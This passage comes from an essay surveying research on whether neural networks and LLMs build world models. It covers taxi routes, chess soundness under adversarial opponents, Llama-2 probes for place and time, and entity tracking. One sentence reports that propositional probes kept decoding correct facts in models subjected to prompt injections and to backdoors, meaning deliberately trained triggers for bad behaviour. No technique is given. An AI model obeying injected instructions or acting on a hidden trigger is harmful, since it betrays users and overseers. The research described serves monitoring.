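The impossible map of Manhattan is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the network had no coherent model of the streets, because Vafa and colleagues inferred the map from the network's routes. A driver with a perfect map will also attempt impossible turns after losing track of where the car is.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-route network's activations and found that this had largely happened. They could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. For each legal move, a probe could also identify the next intersection 89.2% of the time, so the activations encoded how the streets connect.

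The network used this map. In one test, Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the correct final turn from the new position in 93% of cases. It chose that turn in no cases without the edit, and in 8% when they substituted random intersections.

The errors arose because the network packed its codes for about 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activations, where they overlapped. The signal for the true position was usually strong enough to stand out, but it weakened late in long rides that were still far from their destination, and the code for a wrong intersection could then be stronger. When that happened, the network made a turn that might have been legal at the wrong intersection but was illegal at the taxi's real position. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4%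 of the test that had produced the impossible map.

As a check, the team strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for treating equivalent routes alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of the position therefore explains a good part of the failure, though some failures remained.

The taxi network is therefore a clear case of a system that has an accurate model but fails to use it. Its failure also supports part of Marcus's complaint, because its map of the streets was stable but its record of the taxi's position was not. That record serves the same purpose as the foraging ant's estimate of its own position.

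The result also doesn't hold for every taxi network. In the shortest-route network, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with the same accuracy. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still seems right for that network, even though it was the best at finding shortest routes.

### Chess networks against a hostile opponent

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested networks on chess, a more complicated game than Othello. They asked whether any of them was sound, meaning that it never produces an invalid continuation after a valid sequence. If $W(s)$ is the set of legal moves after a sequence $s$, and $m(s)$ is the move the network chooses, soundness requires

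$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every valid sequence after which a legal move exists. One illegal move is enough to disprove it, while no number of legal moves can prove it.

They trained 24 networks on six collections of games with four training methods. Three collections contained random games. The other three contained high-quality games, games by the chess engine Stockfish, and games by human players on the website Lichess. Some networks were trained to predict the next symbol in a game, the usual method, called next-token prediction. Others were trained to spread their predictions evenly over all legal options. Half of the networks also had a probe that learned, during training, to identify the board position.

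In ordinary tests, between 94.65% and 99.98% of the networks' moves were legal. Balogh and Jelasity then had them play Black against opponents that always moved legally. The strongest opponent chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks was sound, and against most of them at least one opponent forced an illegal move in nearly every game.

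The Lichess network trained on next-token prediction seemed to be an exception. When games began with openings from its training games, the strongest opponent got it to make an illegal move in only about 38% of them. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the network avoided illegal moves mainly in familiar positions, so they started new games with random legal moves. The table shows how often each opponent then got an illegal move from it.

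| Opponent's method | After 20 random moves | After 40 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks an illegal reply | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Moves at random | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Plays the network's own preferred legal moves | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Seeks errors in the decoded board | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

The 86.4% figure measures the network's vulnerability to an opponent that can consult its probabilities, which is a very severe test. People aren't sound either, and Marcus asks for a trustworthy model rather than a perfect one. The random opponent's 49.5% is more damaging, because that opponent wasn't looking for mistakes. This result fits Marcus's 2020 complaint that game-playing networks transfer poorly to new circumstances.

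The network with the best ordinary score, 99.98%, made an illegal move in 91% of its games against a random opponent. Game length partly explains this, since the training games stopped at 150 moves and many networks trained to predict all the legal moves failed in longer games. A lasting model of the board should not depend on how many moves led to the position.

### Does the decoded board matter?

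Balogh and Jelasity could decode the board from their networks fairly well with a probe. For the Lichess network trained on next-token prediction, the probe correctly identified about 97% of all squares, and about 92% when they excluded correctly identified empty squares. Yet they conclude that in most of the networks the decoded board plays no causal role in the choice of moves.

An opponent that tried to make the board decoded by the probe as wrong as possible was a weak attacker. In the Lichess tests, it did worse than an opponent that played the network's own preferred moves. When it did get an illegal move from the Lichess network, that move was also illegal on the decoded board 81% of the time. Training a network to report the board made the probe almost perfect but barely reduced illegal moves.

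They also calculated how the activations would have to change to improve the probe's answer and, separately, the predicted move. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so a small change that improved the probe's answer about the board would barely affect the predicted move.

This result can be reconciled with the Othello experiments, in which changing the board changed the moves. Balogh and Jelasity looked only at the last layer and did not edit any board. By the last layer, a network has done nearly all its computation and only has to convert the result into probabilities. If it used the board in the middle layers to work out which moves were legal, a copy left over at the end could be accurate but have no effect. The Othello researchers changed the board over several layers, while the network still had more to compute.

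Balogh and Jelasity's evidence is therefore good reason to doubt that these networks use the board represented in their last layer to choose moves, but much weaker reason to think that they use no board at all. A better test would be to move or remove a piece on the board represented in the middle layers and see whether the predicted moves change to match. If they did, the chess networks would resemble the taxi network in having a usable model that fails in unfamiliar situations. Otherwise, the networks would probably be finding legal moves in some other way, and Marcus could fairly say that decoding a board from a network doesn't show that the network uses it to choose moves.

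## Do general language models represent places, dates and changing situations?

Researchers have looked in general LLMs for particular parts of a world model: where places are, when events happened, and what a short text implies about the people and objects in it. They can't compare the models' activations with one complete board or street map, because the models learn from text about a vast number of real and invented situations.

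### A map inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models. They compiled three lists of places: 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. Three more lists covered time: 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 New York Times headlines. They then trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude or the date from the model's activations at the end of each entry.

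They scored the probes on names left out of the probes' training, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models, which have 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, or adjustable settings.

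| List | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

A probe could score well even if the network had no map. If the activations encoded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates during its own training and put every French town in the middle of France. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give 50%. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised this error from 7.1%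 to 16.4%. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network itself arranges countries in space. The evidence is better for time, since leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 11.5% to 11.9%.

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for signs that the network uses this information. In the 7B model they found a neuron that tracked release dates, and held it at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. When they held a neuron that tracked location at zero, the model got worse at predicting the word "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". These experiments show that single neurons related to place and time affect the output.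 However, Gurnee and Tegmark did not change a city's encoded position and then ask the model what was near that city, so the experiments don't show that the model uses a map.

In one of their smaller results, Gurnee and Tegmark were surprised to find that putting ten random tokens before a name made the probes noticeably less accurate. This bears on Marcus's requirement of stability, because a database entry would not change if random text came before the query.

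### The objections from Marcus and Davis

In his essay *Muddles about Models* (2023), Marcus accepted these results but denied that they reveal a world model. He argued that correlating the locations of cities with what people say about them is "no substitute for a map".

Marcus was partly right that the finding was not new. He pointed to studies from 2009 and 2017 that recovered geography from simple word statistics. Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, so a program that counts which words occur together will put them near each other. Gurnee and Tegmark cite this earlier work, but note that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They showed the effect for tens of thousands of places, many of them obscure.

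The older studies raise a more serious problem, that the map may already be in the data. Li, who also led the work on Othello-GPT, and colleagues say more work is needed to show that Llama-2's map is "learned" in their sense. An obvious next step would be to train equally simple probes on word counts for the same 39,585 places. If they did as well as the probes on Llama-2, the network would have contributed little to the map. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the probes improved over the first half of the network's layers, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the early layers have to combine the pieces of a long name before anything can identify the place.

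Marcus and Davis also pointed out that the published map puts many North American cities in the Atlantic. Such errors are consistent with an $R^2$ of 0.911, which implies a typical error of $\sqrt{1-0.911}$, or about 0.30, times the standard deviation of the true values. If the longitudes had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error would be about 21 degrees, or nearly 1,800 kilometres at New York's latitude. The map can therefore distinguish continents but is far too rough for navigation.

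It isn't clear, though, whether the network or the probe misplaced the cities. A single linear formula had to convert activations into coordinates for the whole world, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the probes simply memorized part of this conversion. The same doubt applies to Davis's remark that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees and doesn't circle back on itself. On that line, Fiji (about 178) and Samoa (about −172) are 350 degrees apart, although the real gap is about 10. But Gurnee and Tegmark chose this scale when they trained the probes. A fairer test would ask the probe for a point on a globe,

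$$(\cos\phi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\phi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\phi)$$

where $\phi$ is latitude and $\lambda$ is longitude, so that Fiji and Samoa would be neighbours.

Davis's best objection concerns whether the model uses the map. He proposed choosing a city that the map puts in the ocean and asking the model how far that city is from one the map places correctly. He would have bet "very long odds" that the answer would not match the map. He may well have been right, but a mismatch could mean either that the model doesn't use its map or that the probe recovered the map incorrectly. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to change a city's encoded position, then ask the model for distances and see whether the answers change.

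Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They assigned fruits to the points of a small grid and took a random walk across it. The models received only the list of fruits along the walk. They then received pairs such as "lime" and "fig", where the second fruit was two steps to the right of the first, and had to complete a new pair.

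In three Qwen3 models, researchers could use a probe to identify neighbouring fruits from the activations, so the models had encoded the grid. The models did much better at the task when the prompt also included solved examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places. These examples did not make the encoded grid easier to decode, but deleting it then harmed the predictions more, so the models were relying on it more. A model can therefore contain a usable map and largely fail to use it, as Davis suspected of Llama-2, and a better prompt can partly correct this.

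### Who is the nurse?

The locations of cities rarely change, so even a perfect map of the world wouldn't show that an LLM can update a record. Marcus raised this problem in the same essay. He conjectured that if you stopped a chess game with ChatGPT after 37 moves and asked how many white bishops were left, you couldn't rely on the answer.

Before a model can update facts about individuals, it has to track which facts belong to whom. A network that reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." could encode both names and both jobs without encoding who has which job. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a way to recover the pairs. As *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, ordinary probes first identify the individual concepts. A second step compares their activations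 in a "binding subspace", the part of the activations where concepts that belong together have similar values. "Greg" matches "nurse" there but not "physicist", so the method returns the statement WorksAs(Greg, nurse), which is much like an entry in one of Marcus's databases.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reported that simple linear methods can use the activations of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B to identify which entity and which relation a word belongs to.

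The probes often stayed correct when the model's answers were wrong. Feng and colleagues tested models with gender bias, prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input to hijack the model) and backdoors (triggers for bad behaviour deliberately trained into the model). In all three settings, the decoded statements still matched the text. This is strong evidence that, at least for simple facts, a wrong answer doesn't show that a language model lacks a world model.

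Marcus worries about harder cases, including dynamic updates and situations with incomplete information. The experiments with Greg and Laura can't resolve these concerns, because they used a limited set of possible facts and did not include anyone changing jobs.

### Boxes whose contents change

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied the harder case. Their texts describe seven numbered boxes and then a series of changes. In one example, the model reads that someone puts a watch into Box 1, removes a jar from Box 2 and moves an apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue. A running record of the three boxes involved would look like this:

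| After this step | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

To find out whether LLMs keep such a record, Tang and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the activations at the last word of the text. The first kind predicted which box, if any, held each object. The second predicted only whether each object was in the box being queried. In CodeLlama-13B, a model with extra training on computer code, the first kind stayed below 0.3 accuracy on objects mentioned in the text, while the second reached nearly 0.9.

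Guessing would score about 0.12 on the first task and 0.5 on the second. The whole-scene probes closed at most about 20% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, and the others about 80%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects from all over the text at once when it reaches the question, rather than updating a scene as it reads.

A failed probe is weak evidence by itself. Linear probes also did badly on Othello-GPT until researchers changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours". But Tang and colleagues also looked for updated box contents at the phrases that describe each change, and didn't find them either. They then worked out how the model handles removal and used this to predict errors that nobody had tested for.

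After an instruction to remove the jar from Box 2, the model attaches a kind of "removed" tag to the word "jar". The tag makes the model less likely to name a jar in its answer, whichever box the question is about. In the original test each object was in only one box, so this shortcut always gave the right result. It should fail when an object with the same name remains somewhere else, or when someone puts the object back. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

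| Situation | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the text says to remove it from Box 0 | Hat still in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill; someone removes the one in Box 0 | Pill still in Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | Peach in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is a little unfair, since a person might assume that the writer meant the hat in Box 3. The pills are a better test. They pose the same problem as the two identical bears in *The Algebraic Mind*, because the model has to distinguish two individuals of the same kind. To confirm the cause, Tang and colleagues erased the tag in cases where CodeLlama-13B had failed. The missing pill came back in 73% of cases, but the peach in only 24%, probably because with the peach the model also has to get the order of events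 right.

This is the best support so far for Marcus's view that LLMs don't keep an updated record. They could still work out the current state of a scene when asked, just as a bank could store only a list of transactions and add them up whenever a customer asks for a balance. The bank's answers would be just as accurate as if it had updated the balance each time. The text given to an LLM is a similar list of changes. CodeLlama-13B combines them badly because its rule for removals ignores which box they apply to. Llama-3.1-70B made far fewer of these errors, so the weakness seems to shrink as models improve.

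### Following objects through a story

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They thought the boxes were more like a logic puzzle than ordinary reading, so they wrote short stories about people tidying a room. In one, Anna puts a postcard into a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch into the box. The reader must then say where one of the objects is.

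They gave the stories to 48 people and a range of models. People got 75.3% of the open questions right overall, and their accuracy fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for the hardest ones they read. They scored 79.3% when they could choose between answers. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, stayed near 100% at every level of difficulty. Even a model with 410 million parameters matched people when the test only compared the probabilities it gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation. Earlier studies with the boxes had found reliable tracking only in much larger models with extensive training on code.

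When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words, or with absurd choices such as a volcano or happiness, accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. The models therefore weren't relying on familiar associations, such as keys with drawers.

The comparison favors the models, however. People had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, apparently from memory, while the models could draw on every word of the text. Some human errors must also reflect inattention, since people missed 13% of the questions even in the simplest stories, where a single object goes into a single place. Still, the results quantify Scott Alexander's point that people make mistakes about the world too.

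The two studies are also more consistent with each other than their titles suggest. A model can answer a question about the scarf just by finding the last sentence that moves it. It can do this after reading the question, without having kept track of anything else. A question about the contents of a box is harder because the answer may be spread over several sentences. And no object in the tidying stories leaves the scene, so a faulty rule for removals would rarely show. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that we can't tell from scores alone how the models find their answers.

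Small changes of wording in a conversation can be harder for language models to track than moving objects. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2025) took dialogues, such as one about whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and changed a word or two, such as "didn't" to "did". GPT-3.5 answered about 71% of the questions correctly on the original dialogues and about the same share on the altered ones, but it got an original and all its altered versions right only 43% of the time. Part of the problem was a bias towards answering "no". GPT-3.5 was right on 94% of the questions whose answer was "no" and only 53% of those whose answer was "yes". A model that tends to answer "no" will fail this test even if it has understood many of the dialogues.

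### Older models and written reasoning

Nearly all this evidence on updating comes from models that were well behind the best ones by late 2026. CodeLlama dates from 2023, and Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 from 2024. The experiment with fruits used newer models, but its grids stayed the same while the models read about them. The texts were also short. Drożdż and Heilbron point out that LLMs much larger than their smallest ones still do worse than people at subtler tasks with longer stories, such as finding plot holes.

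The models also had to answer immediately. Tang and colleagues asked for a direct completion, and Drożdż and Heilbron's prompt for open questions forbade reasoning and allowed only a single word. A reasoning model could instead list what is in each box after every change and then answer from the latest list. Tang and colleagues suggest why this helps. In CodeLlama-13B, the signal linking a removal to a particular box faded as more changes followed, and written steps reduce the amount of text over which such a signal has to last.

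A written list meets most of Marcus's definition because it persists, the model can update it, and anyone can inspect it. But the list is outside the network, and the model still has to interpret each event correctly before recording it, as it would with an external database.
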